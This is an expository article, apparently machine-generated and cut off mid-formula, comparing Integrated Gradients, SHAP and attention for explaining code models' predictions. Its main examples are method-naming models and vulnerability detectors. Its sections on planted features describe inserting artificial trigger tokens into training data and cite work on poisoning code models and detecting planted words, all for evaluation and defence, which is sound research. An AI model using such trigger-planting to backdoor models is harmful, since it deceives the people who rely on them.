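# How Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention compare at locating the input features a code model relies on

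## Code models, attribution scores and the question of what a model relies on

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts something about it, or generates text or more code from it. Some code models suggest function names, some flag security flaws, and the large language models behind programming assistants write whole programs. The output doesn't show which parts of the input produced it. Attribution methods are meant to show this by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to a single prediction. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention weights are three common ways to get these scores. They often rank different parts of the same program highest, so researchers have tried to find out which comes closest to identifying the parts the model relies on.

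### What a code model takes in

Before a network can process a program, software splits the text into tokens, such as names, keywords, operators, numbers and brackets. The statement `mItems.add(position);` makes seven tokens. No fixed vocabulary covers all the names programmers invent, so many code models work with subword tokens, which are parts of names. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) splits `classTypes` into `class` and `types`. Later models often use byte-pair encoding, which builds subwords from frequent character sequences and can split a name where no programmer would. Each subword gets its own attribution score, so anyone who wants one score for the whole name has to decide how to combine them.

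Other models work on the abstract syntax tree, the structure a parser builds from a program. Its leaves are the tokens, and its inner nodes stand for grammatical constructs such as a method call or an `if` statement. Allamanis and colleagues turned this tree into a graph by adding edges that link each variable to the places where the program last read or wrote it. In such models, an attribution method can assign weight to an inner node, which doesn't correspond to any single word in the code.

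### The tasks and the models

In method naming, the model receives the body of a function and has to produce the function's name. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) describe a model of the same name that gave `reverseArray` a probability of 77% for a Java method that copies an array into a new one in reverse order. The model breaks the syntax tree into paths from one leaf to another, turns each path into a vector, and averages the vectors using learned weights. Fernandes, Allamanis and Brockschmidt (2018), in *Structured Neural Summarization*, used seq-GNN for the same task, which runs a sequence network over the subword tokens and passes the result through a graph network. They also found that a third of the subwords in method names occur in the method's own code. A model can therefore get part of the answer by copying, which matters when interpreting an explanation that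 highlights a name.

Variable misuse is a bug in which the programmer uses the wrong variable but the code still compiles. Allamanis and colleagues found a case in RavenDB, an open-source C# project, where a test checked the variable `clazz` twice and never checked `first`. Their model was a gated graph neural network (GGNN), in which every node of the program graph repeatedly passes messages to its neighbours and updates its own state. It receives the program with one variable blanked out and chooses among all the variables that would compile there. *What does Transformer learn about source code?* (2022) uses a later form of the task, in which the model must also locate the bug or report that there is none.

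Vulnerability detection asks whether code contains a security flaw. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for this task and found that 88% of them treated it as a yes-or-no question about a single function. Summarization and code generation have longer outputs. A summarization model writes a sentence or so describing what a function does, and a generation model writes code from a description in ordinary language.

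For these last three tasks the usual choice is a transformer, a network that relates all the tokens of its input to one another through attention. The common designs differ in which half of the original architecture they keep:

- CodeBERT, from Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, is an encoder. It turns the input into one vector per token plus a vector for the whole, and users train it further for a task such as code search. It has 125 million parameters and learned from six programming languages.
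- CodeT5, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeT5*, adds a decoder that writes output. Part of its training consists of picking out identifiers, the names that developers choose, and restoring them where they are hidden. Its training inputs ran to at most 512 tokens, according to *Dr. Boot* (2025).
- Decoder-only language models, the design of GPT (2018) and of OpenAI's code model Codex (2021), predict each next token from the ones before it. Developers use models of this type to generate code from a prompt.

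Most comparisons of attribution methods on code used the older and smaller of these networks. The broadest head-to-head test, in *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021), covers code2vec, seq-GNN, GGNN and CodeBERT. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that current language models have one to several trillion parameters, several thousand times as many as CodeBERT. That paper tests its own Shapley-based method, FeatureSHAP, on large language models, but compares it with random scores and scores made up by a language model, not with Integrated Gradients or attention. There is therefore little evidence about how the three methods rank on the models people now use.

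### Attribution scores and rankings

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the problem in general terms. A model *f* maps an input with *d* features, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*_d), to a number *f*(*x*), such as its score for the label "vulnerable". An attribution method divides the credit for *f*(*x*) among the features by giving each one a score. For code models, a feature is usually a token or a node of the syntax tree, and a line's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Tests on code mostly evaluate the ranking of features from highest to lowest score, rather than the scores themselves.

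Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes with the numbers that encode each token. Integrated Gradients, one of these methods, adds up the slopes along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Shapley methods such as SHAP estimate how much the output changes, on average, when a feature is added to each possible combination of the other features. Attention methods use the weights that the network applies when it mixes information from one part of the input into another.

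One example in the WheaCha paper is a small function that fetches a list called `mItems`, checks that a position is valid, calls `mItems.add(position, genItem())`, sends a notification and writes a log message. The seq-GNN model correctly predicted its name, `addItem`. Integrated Gradients ranked `position` (with a score of 0.081) and `log` (0.073) among the top five tokens. But when Wang and colleagues cut the program down piece by piece, they found that the fragment `mItems.add()` was enough for the model to predict `addItem`, and that removing it changed the prediction to `retQueue`. None of the fragment's tokens were in the top five. This counts against Integrated Gradients only if the fragment is what the model relies on, and there are reasons to hesitate before accepting that.

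Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues that ran six attribution methods on four tasks and compared how they ranked features for the same predictions. The median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The methods disagree partly because they compare the input with different references and define the absence of a feature differently. A score measures how much credit a feature gets relative to the chosen reference, and it equals the causal effect of editing the program only under further assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

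### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Vulnerability detectors illustrate the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) shows a piece of C code that reserves ten bytes with `ALLOCA(10)` and then copies ten integers into them, writing past the end of the buffer. A security engineer would point to the allocation and the copy. Suppose a detector correctly labels this code vulnerable, but does so because of the pattern of brackets and commas. An explanation that highlights the allocation and the copy would then be plausible but wrong about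 the model. A faithful explanation would highlight the punctuation, and most readers would take that for a malfunction.

*VulDeePecker* (2018) was an early deep-learning detector of vulnerable code. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp and colleagues (2020) trained it on its original dataset and used an attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to pick out the ten most important tokens in each snippet. These included an opening bracket in 61% of snippets and a comma in 26%, although both tokens are common in safe and unsafe code alike. Such scores are weak evidence alone, because the attribution method could be at fault, but a second finding does not depend on it. A simple linear classifier that looked only at runs of three tokens, and ignored the order of those runs in the program, caught 96% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 82% for VulDeePecker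 at the same false-alarm rate. The preprocessing had also replaced numbers with placeholders and cut every snippet to 50 tokens, so some snippets no longer contained enough information to tell whether the data fitted the buffer.

Newer detectors have the same problem. Das and colleagues tested five of them, including the transformer-based LineVul, on vulnerable programs they had rewritten to remove the flaw. In about 84% of cases, the detector still classified the program as vulnerable, so its prediction could not have depended on the flaw alone.

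*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by having experts mark the important lines and checking which attribution method ranks them highest. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human labels should not be used to test faithfulness, because they record what the model *should* use. If a detector ignores the flaw, a faithful method will rank the flawed line low and fail such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg point instead to tests that delete the highest-ranked features and check whether the prediction changes.

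Jacovi and Goldberg also caution against assuming that some explanations are faithful by construction. Attention is the usual candidate because its weights are part of the network's computation, but a large weight does not necessarily mark a token the prediction depends on. The same caution applies to language models that explain themselves in words. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours explanations that sound right over explanations that are faithful. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than dismissing it as unattainable, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same approach. At a minimum, a method's output must change when the model's weights are randomized, or it explains nothing about the model.

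### Why anyone wants to know

Researchers most commonly study what a code model relies on to find shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Accuracy figures do not reveal them. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured recall, the share of vulnerable programs that a detector catches, and found values in the high 90s. They then shrank each program to the smallest piece that the detector still classified as vulnerable. When they counted a success only if that piece contained the original flaw, recall fell below 60. Risse and colleagues got results comparable to those of leading detectors from a simple classifier that used only word counts. They also judged that for more than 90% of the functions in popular datasets, the function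 alone is not enough to decide whether it is vulnerable, because the answer depends on how the rest of the program calls it. A detector that scores well on such functions must therefore be relying on something other than the vulnerability itself.

To repair a detector that takes shortcuts, a developer needs to know which ones it takes, and guessing is slow. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) first tested a suspected reliance on variable and function names by replacing names at random, and performance did not drop. Only changes designed to reveal this reliance exposed it. A reliable ranking of tokens would have suggested which features to test. As Suneja and colleagues point out, an attribution method can show what a model uses, but whether that is a legitimate sign of a flaw is a question about security.

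A developer with a single prediction has a more immediate need, which is to decide whether to accept it. For generated code, Vitale and colleagues describe a choice between checking every line, which takes up the time the tool was supposed to save, and checking none, which is reckless. If an explanation gives one requirement in the prompt almost no weight, the developer knows where to look first, since the model may have ignored it (or the requirement may have been superfluous). The 37 practitioners they surveyed found such explanations helpful, which is encouraging about their usefulness but, by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, is no evidence of faithfulness. The difference matters in practice because a reviewer who sees the flawed line of a program highlighted has every reason to trust the detector, even if it would have given the same verdict with the flaw repaired.

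## Establishing which tokens or lines count as the right answer

To check whether a model used the lines that an attribution method highlights, researchers compare them with a reference set, the tokens or lines that count as the right answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of right answer: the features responsible for the true label, and the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the correct relationship. Someone who understands a program can, in principle, identify the lines that make it vulnerable, but finding the lines a detector uses requires experiments on the detector, because the source code doesn't show them.

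Researchers have built reference sets for code by cutting programs down until the model's prediction changes, by taking the lines that security fixes changed, and by recording what programmers look at. For text, they have also planted features that a model is bound to learn.

### Minimal fragments

Wang and colleagues divide each program into "wheat", the part that accounts for the prediction, and "chaff", everything else. The wheat is a minimal fragment, and it has to meet four conditions:

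- **Constituent:** its tokens all occur in the program, in the same order.
- **Sufficient:** the model makes the same prediction for the fragment alone as for the whole program.
- **Necessary:** the model makes a different prediction for the program without the fragment.
- **Minimum:** no shorter fragment meets the other three conditions.

For a model *M* and a program *P*, the fragment *W* has the fewest tokens of any fragment that satisfies both *M*(*W*) = *M*(*P*) and *M*(*P* \ *W*) ≠ *M*(*P*). To compute *P* \ *W*, software removes *W*'s branches from the syntax tree, attaches any leftover nodes further up the tree, and turns the result back into code.

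The `addItem` function shows why sufficiency isn't enough. Given the whole function, seq-GNN assigned `addItem` a probability of 0.743 and the runner-up, `retQueue`, 0.101. The statement `log("Add item;")` on its own also produces `addItem`, so it is sufficient. But removing it hardly changes the probabilities of the top five names, so it is not necessary, and it would be odd to call it the reason for the prediction. The fragment `mItems.add()` is both sufficient and necessary. An explanation must also be minimal, because otherwise the whole function body would qualify.

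In the same example, removing `mItems.add()` leaves the log statement in place. That statement alone would be enough for the model to predict `addItem`, but with the other remaining code around it, the model predicts `retQueue`. Adding code to a sufficient fragment can therefore make it insufficient, so sufficient fragments are hard to search for.

### Searching for the fragment

A program of *n* tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, too many to test unless the program is very short. Programmers face a similar problem when they look for the smallest part of a long input that still crashes their software, and they usually solve it with delta debugging. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) applied this method to code models in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, under the name SIVAND.

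SIVAND splits the program into two parts and runs the model on each part alone. If one part keeps the original prediction, SIVAND discards the rest and repeats the process on that part. Otherwise it tries leaving out each part in turn, and if that fails too, it splits the program into twice as many parts. It stops when it can't remove any single token without changing the prediction. Rabin and colleagues give the example of an Android method that code2vec correctly named `onCreate`. Working character by character, SIVAND reduced it to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, and the model still gave the right name a probability of 0.79. SIVAND had removed the call to `setContentView`, which an Android developer would recognise, early on with almost no effect on the prediction. On average, SIVAND removed 61 to 62% of the removable tokens in method naming and 89 to 94% in variable misuse. It could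 remove about as much when the original prediction was wrong as when it was correct.

SIVAND tests only whether a fragment is sufficient for the prediction. Wang and colleagues found that removing its fragments from the original programs hardly ever changed the prediction, so most of them are unnecessary, like the log statement and unlike `mItems.add()`.

Adding the necessity test doesn't fully fix delta debugging, because the procedure assumes that predictions are monotonic, meaning that if a fragment passes the tests, every larger piece of the program containing it also passes. On `addItem`, delta debugging narrows the program to five elements (`size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`). The right answer is just `mItems` and `add`, but removing any one of the other three alone leaves a piece that fails the sufficiency test, so delta debugging stops with all five.

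Wang and colleagues' search method, Reduce and Mutate, starts with Reduce, which breaks the function into statements and tests each one alone. In the example, the first three statements fail the sufficiency test. The fourth, `mItems.add(position, genItem());`, passes because the model makes the same prediction from it alone, and removing it changes the prediction. Reduce still tests the remaining statements, in case another one qualifies, and rejects the log statement as unnecessary. If no single statement had passed, Reduce would have tested every pair, then every group of three. The search could take exponential time, but in more than a million programs it never needed groups of more than three statements.

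Mutate then trims what is left. It works through the syntax tree from the leaves upwards and tries to delete each leaf. If a deletion breaks one of the conditions, it tries replacing the name with a word the model has never seen. This handles cases where the model relies on a construct, such as access to a field of an object, but not on the field's name. In the example, Mutate can neither delete nor replace `mItems` or `add`, but it can delete `position` and then `genItem()`. It repeats the pass until nothing changes, which leaves `mItems.add()`.

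Non-monotonic predictions can also make this search keep surplus code, but this does less harm because the surplus always comes from the same few statements as the fragment. Delta debugging under the same two tests left 10 to 17 tokens on average, while Reduce and Mutate left 5.7 to 9.9. The two methods found the same fragment in fewer than 9% of programs, and delta debugging never found a smaller one.

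### Whether the fragments hold up

Reduce and Mutate does not guarantee the shortest possible fragment, so Wang and colleagues checked it by brute force. For 79,208 fragments, they tested every subsequence of the program's tokens up to the fragment's length and found nothing smaller. This took almost three months. The result is good evidence that the search works on those programs, but they chose functions with few tokens or small fragments to keep the computation feasible. The check covered code2vec, seq-GNN and two other models, but not GGNN or CodeBERT.

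A harder objection is that the fragments are out of distribution, meaning they look nothing like the programs in the training data. A model trained on whole functions receives half a dozen tokens that often don't compile, and its answer may be poor evidence of how it handles real code. This objection applies much more to the sufficiency test than to the necessity test, which usually leaves most of the function in place.

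Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, develop the objection for text models. Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, they argue, but a score based on unfamiliar inputs may not. Suppose a model has learned to rate single words as positive or negative, and a researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Every score then depends on the model's output for the mask token. Because that token never occurred in training, random starting weights and training settings largely determine the output, and the data can't. Hase, Xie and Bansal do not accept the more common version of the objection, that nobody can tell whether a prediction changed because information was missing or because the input looked strange. They reply that, for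 one particular trained model, the edit caused the change either way.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on cut-down inputs too. They gave it a second copy of every training input with only 5 to 50% of the tokens left, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. But this produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. Wang and colleagues addressed this by retraining their models on fragments and then checking whether each test program still had the same minimal fragment as before. They added about 1.9 million cut-down programs to the training and validation data, after asking 458 students and 84 professional developers whether the original label still suited each one. Programs kept the label if two people approved it and got a new one otherwise.

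| Model and dataset | Average tokens in fragment | Purely lexical | Unchanged after retraining: Wang and colleagues | Unchanged after retraining: SIVAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, Java-small | 8.5 | 59% | 92.5% | 46.2% |
| code2vec, Java-med | 9.9 | 51% | 96.8% | 37.8% |
| code2vec, Java-large | 9.6 | 50% | not tested | not tested |
| seq-GNN, Java-small | 6.7 | 78% | 94.8% | 44.9% |
| seq-GNN, Java-med | 6.8 | 64% | 97.3% | 41.2% |
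| seq-GNN, Java-large | 5.7 | 71% | not tested | not tested |
| GGNN, C# | 6.8 | 53% | 93.9% | 38.4% |
| CodeBERT, Java | 6.8 | 49% | 96.5% | 41.9% |

Retraining left the fragments largely unchanged in more than nine programs out of ten, which suggests that they don't depend on accidents of the starting weights. However, some of this agreement comes from the added data, which teach a model to answer `addItem` for pieces like `mItems.add()`, the same kind of piece the search returns. The comparison with SIVAND is also harder to interpret than it looks. Many different fragments can be sufficient, and delta debugging stops at whichever one it reaches, so a slight change in the model can make it return a different one.

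More than one fragment can also pass both the sufficiency and the necessity test. After retraining, between 0.8 and 3.9% of programs had an entirely different fragment. Wang and colleagues found that in these cases the new fragment had already passed both tests on the original model and was not chosen only because it was longer. The share of programs with a second qualifying fragment could be much larger than 3.9%, since retraining reveals one only when it changes which fragment is shortest. The brute-force check doesn't measure this share either, because it looked only for smaller fragments. The search returns one fragment per program, so an attribution method gets no credit for ranking the tokens of another qualifying fragment highest.

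The two tests also detect only changes in the top prediction. Suppose a token raises the probability of `addItem` from 0.5 to 0.7, but `addItem` would be the top prediction even without it. The token may well fall outside the fragment, although an attribution method that divides the probability among tokens should give it a good share. Wang and colleagues cite this difference in criteria as the reason Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention cover the fragments poorly.

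Wang and colleagues call a fragment lexical if each of its statements is a single identifier, and between half and three quarters of the fragments are lexical. For one sorting method, the fragment is the variable name `swapped`. Nearly all the other fragments are short expressions such as `parseInt(nextToken())`. For the two graph models, at most 2.7% of fragments depended on the extra edges that record how data moves through the program. Testing an explanation method against minimal fragments therefore largely measures whether it ranks a few decisive names near the top.

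### Lines changed by a security fix

For vulnerability detectors, researchers usually take the reference set from the software's history. The most widely used source is Big-Vul, a dataset that Fan and colleagues compiled from publicly recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects between 2002 and 2019. *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) reports that it contains 188,636 functions from 348 projects, of which 10,900 are vulnerable. In the median vulnerable function, 7% of the lines are labeled vulnerable.

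The labels come from the commit that fixed the flaw. The lines it deleted, including the old versions of changed lines, are labelled as the vulnerable lines of the old function. In the download tool curl, for instance, one fix replaced `len -= cut` with `len -= cut + 1`, so the reference set for that function would be the single line `len -= cut`. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) follows this rule. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also includes lines connected to the deleted ones through data or control flow, so the same function can have a reference set of one line in one test and many in another. When the flaw is a missing check and the fix only adds that check, no line is deleted, so the simpler rule produces no labels.

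The lines a fix changes are not always the lines where the flaw takes effect. Cheng and colleagues give an example from SARD, a collection of mostly artificial test cases. The program reserves 50 characters for `data`, and a later `memmove` call copies 99 characters out of it, reading past the end. The fix changes the three lines that reserve and fill `data`, but the flaw takes effect at the `memmove`. SARD labels the lines that trigger a flaw, while Big-Vul labels only the lines a fix changed. With labels like Big-Vul's, an explanation that picked out only the `memmove` would score zero, even though a security analyst would find it useful.

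Some labels are also wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Croft and colleagues that found inaccurate labels in Big-Vul, mainly because it is hard to tell which lines of a commit belong to the security fix. Sometimes a second patch follows the first, so the version of the function between them is labeled both fixed and vulnerable.

Even with perfect labels, these tests would still measure the detector and the explanation method at once, which is the main difficulty. An attribution method can rank the flawed line first only if the detector uses that line and the method reveals it, so a low score could be the fault of either. The detector Reveal correctly classified the curl function as vulnerable, but none of the five explanation methods that Cheng and colleagues tried on it pointed to the `len -= cut` line. All five may have been wrong, but it is just as possible that Reveal never used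 the line and they were right to leave it out.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn, like Cheng and colleagues, score explanations only for functions that the detector classified correctly. This removes the most obvious failures, but a detector can be right for the wrong reason. That was probably true of the detectors that gave the same verdict after Das and colleagues repaired the flaw. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* acknowledges that agreement with the fixed lines cannot show how much an explanation influences the detector's decision, and adds separate measures for that. Comparing several methods on the same detector helps somewhat, but a method could still score best by favouring the kind of line that programmers tend to change, regardless of how the detector reached its decision.

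To bring the two questions closer together, Cheng and colleagues retrained the detectors on a balanced subset of the data in which vulnerable and safe samples differed only in the text of the fixed lines. A detector that does well on this data can rely on little else, so the fixed lines are a much better guide to what it uses.

### What programmers look at

The reference set can also come from programmers. Researchers can track their eyes while they do the same task as the model, such as summarizing a function, or ask them to mark the parts that matter. Agreement with these data measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, not faithfulness. The first flawed evaluation method listed in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) is using human explanations as the ground truth.

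Experience with ordinary text is another practical reason for caution. Sarpong and Commey describe ERASER, a benchmark in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Methods that did well on tests of the model's own behaviour often failed to find the words people had marked. The location of a vulnerability is at least a technical fact, but two programmers can read the same function differently and both understand it.

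### Planted features

Researchers can remove most of the uncertainty about what a model uses by deciding it in advance. In a planted-feature test, they add an artificial clue to the training data, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and check whether each attribution method ranks the clue first.

The confirmation matters because the decision boundary a network learns can disagree with the feature importances built into its training data. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows this in a small neural network trained on artificial data. Scoring explanations against the built-in importances would have counted the network's behaviour as errors in the explanations.

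In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a careful version of the test for text classifiers. They invented tokens that did not occur in any of their three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments. They then copied some of the real examples, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each copy's label by a rule. Under the simplest rule, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. A second rule applied only if an additional token was present, and under a third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger.

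A model trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right on a test set in which every example contained the clue. A model of the same design trained on the original data got 50% on the same test set, which is chance level, so nothing else in the examples revealed the label. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by at most 0.6 points, so the model could still do its real task.

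Bastings and colleagues scored each method by precision, the share of the planted tokens among its top-ranked tokens, counting one top token for the one-token rule and two for the others. They tested simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to the predictions for many partly masked copies of the input. They did not include attention or SHAP. For BERT, a transformer of the same general design as CodeBERT, the results on the longer film reviews were:

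| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients from mask tokens | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients from all-zero embeddings | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients from padding tokens | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The last three rows all apply Integrated Gradients to the same models and differ only in the baseline, the neutral input from which the method measures contributions. Changing the baseline moved precision on the simplest rule from 0.28 to 0.99. Using 1,000 steps between the baseline and the real input instead of 100 made little difference. Wang and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline in their comparison on code. That was one of the weaker settings here, but this result comes from film reviews and may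 not carry over to programs.

The best method also depends on the network. The length of the gradient vector did very well on BERT, but its precision on the two-token rules was only about 0.5 on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads the text word by word. Gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, always found the planted token in the LSTM when there was just one, but its precision fell to 0.35 on one of the two-token rules. A method that passes the simplest test can therefore still miss slightly more complicated clues.

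A planted clue is also easier to learn than most of what a model picks up from real data. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019) warns that models trained on artificial tasks may learn simpler functions than real applications need, so an explanation method could do well on those tasks and fail on real ones. Mixing the planted examples into real data, as Bastings and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but the clue is still artificial. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used a more natural clue, the names of actors in film reviews, and traced its effect to particular attention heads (the units that compute attention weights) that pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review.

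For code, the closest work is in security. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) uses Integrated Gradients as part of a defence that searches training data for words an attacker may have planted. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) looks for such words by deleting one token at a time and measuring how predictable the remaining code is to a language model. Both papers aim to detect planted words, not to compare attribution methods. No one seems to have used planted features to compare Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention on code yet, though the procedure would carry over with few changes. The same procedure could also test the search for minimal fragments, because if a model is known to use one planted name, Reduce and Mutate should return only that name.

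## Scoring tokens with gradients and Shapley values

A test that uses a reference set also needs a ranking of the program's tokens. Gradient and Shapley methods both produce one, but each has several settings, and changing them can change the ranking.

Two toy models show how the methods work. The first computes min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and the second computes *x*₁·*x*₂². In both, *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand for two tokens, with 1 meaning present and 0 meaning absent. Both models output 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). In the first model, either token alone produces the full output, as in a detector that flags any function calling `strcpy` or `gets`. The second model outputs 0 unless both tokens are present.

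### Plain gradients

For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. Computing it for all the tokens takes one forward pass, which runs the model, and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. The simplest gradient method, saliency, uses the absolute value of the gradient as the score. Gradient times input uses the product of the gradient and the input, and keeps the sign. In a linear model, this product is exactly what each feature adds to the output.

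Neural networks aren't linear, so a gradient can be zero even for tokens the output depends on. In the first toy model at (1, 1), the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in either token has no effect. Both gradients are zero, and so is gradient times input, although the output would fall to 0 if both tokens were removed. This is called saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same small network to show that removing one token at a time doesn't help either, because the remaining token keeps the output at 1. Code has many places where this can happen, because a variable name often occurs several times in a function and each occurrence can stand in for the others.

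Thresholds can also make gradient times input jump. Suppose a unit outputs zero until its input reaches 10 and then outputs the excess over 10. Just below 10, the score is zero. At 10.01, the score is 10.01, although the output is only 0.01. Even without thresholds, the scores needn't add up to anything meaningful. In the second toy model, the scores at (1, 1) are 1 and 2, which sum to 3, while the output is 1.

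### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between the baseline input *x*′ and the real input *x*. The score for feature *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's total change along it.

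In the toy models the line consists of the points (α, α). The first model's output there is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each token is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and zero afterwards, so each token gets a score of 0.5. In the second model the gradients along the line are α² for *x*₁ and 2α² for *x*₂, which average to 1/3 and 2/3.

In both cases the scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. So if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score, which plain gradients don't guarantee. Integrated Gradients also gives identical scores for two networks that compute the same function with different weights. This is useful because training can arrive at either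 set of weights by chance.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over *m* evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. For the second toy model, their formula with 20 steps gives scores of 0.359 and 0.718, which total about 1.08 instead of 1. With 300 steps, the total is 1.005. Individual token scores can be wrong even when the total is correct, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

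Using unevenly spaced points can reduce the number needed. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses the points and their weights so that the sum is exact for polynomials up to a certain degree. Two such points are enough to get exactly 1/3 and 2/3 in the second toy model. A transformer needs more because it is not a polynomial. The paper's formula for this step omits the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ), probably by mistake, since its general definition includes it. Software that followed the printed formula would compute an average gradient rather than Integrated Gradients.

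### From embedding numbers to token scores

Integrated Gradients takes the gradient with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. It can't take the gradient with respect to the token itself, because tokens are discrete and there are no values between `add` and `remove`. CodeBERT's embeddings have 768 numbers each, so the method produces 768 scores per token, which the user has to combine.

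Adding up a token's scores across its embedding dimensions preserves completeness, because the token scores then add up to the difference in output. For gradient times input, the equivalent is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which Cheng and colleagues used on vulnerability detectors. Another option is the length of the vector of scores (its L2 norm), which is never negative and does not preserve completeness. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) use the L2 norm in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, where they apply Integrated Gradients inside a transformer layer.

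Choosing between the sum and the length can reverse a ranking. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and one token scored 0.30 and −0.28 while another scored 0.10 and 0.05. The second token ranks higher by sum (0.15 against 0.02), but the first ranks higher by length (0.41 against 0.11). The sum measures how far the token moved the output overall, while the length also counts effects that cancelled each other out.

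Once each token has a single score, the user must decide how to treat negative scores. A positive score means that the token pushed the model towards its prediction, and a negative score means that it pushed the model away. In a function that a detector flags as vulnerable, for example, a bounds check may have a large negative score, which puts it near the top of a ranking by absolute value but at the bottom of a signed ranking. The signed ranking is the more natural choice when the reference set consists of tokens that support the prediction, but absolute values are better for finding everything the model responds to.

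Absolute values can also hide disagreement between methods. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues explain one VulDeePecker prediction with several methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives two of the variables positive scores, while LIME gives them negative ones. A ranking by absolute value could place both variables near the top under each method, even though the explanations contradict each other.

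For tests on vulnerable lines, Pintore and colleagues sum the token scores in each line and rescale the sums to between 0 and 1 to compare methods whose scores differ in scale. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) also sums token scores. Summing favours long lines, especially when the token scores are absolute values. For example, a line of twelve unimportant tokens scoring 0.02 each reaches 0.24 and outranks a short line whose only relevant token scores 0.20. Signed scores reduce this effect because small positive and negative values partly cancel out.

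### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings or costs among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to features under the name SHAP. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present. For *d* features, the score of feature *i* is

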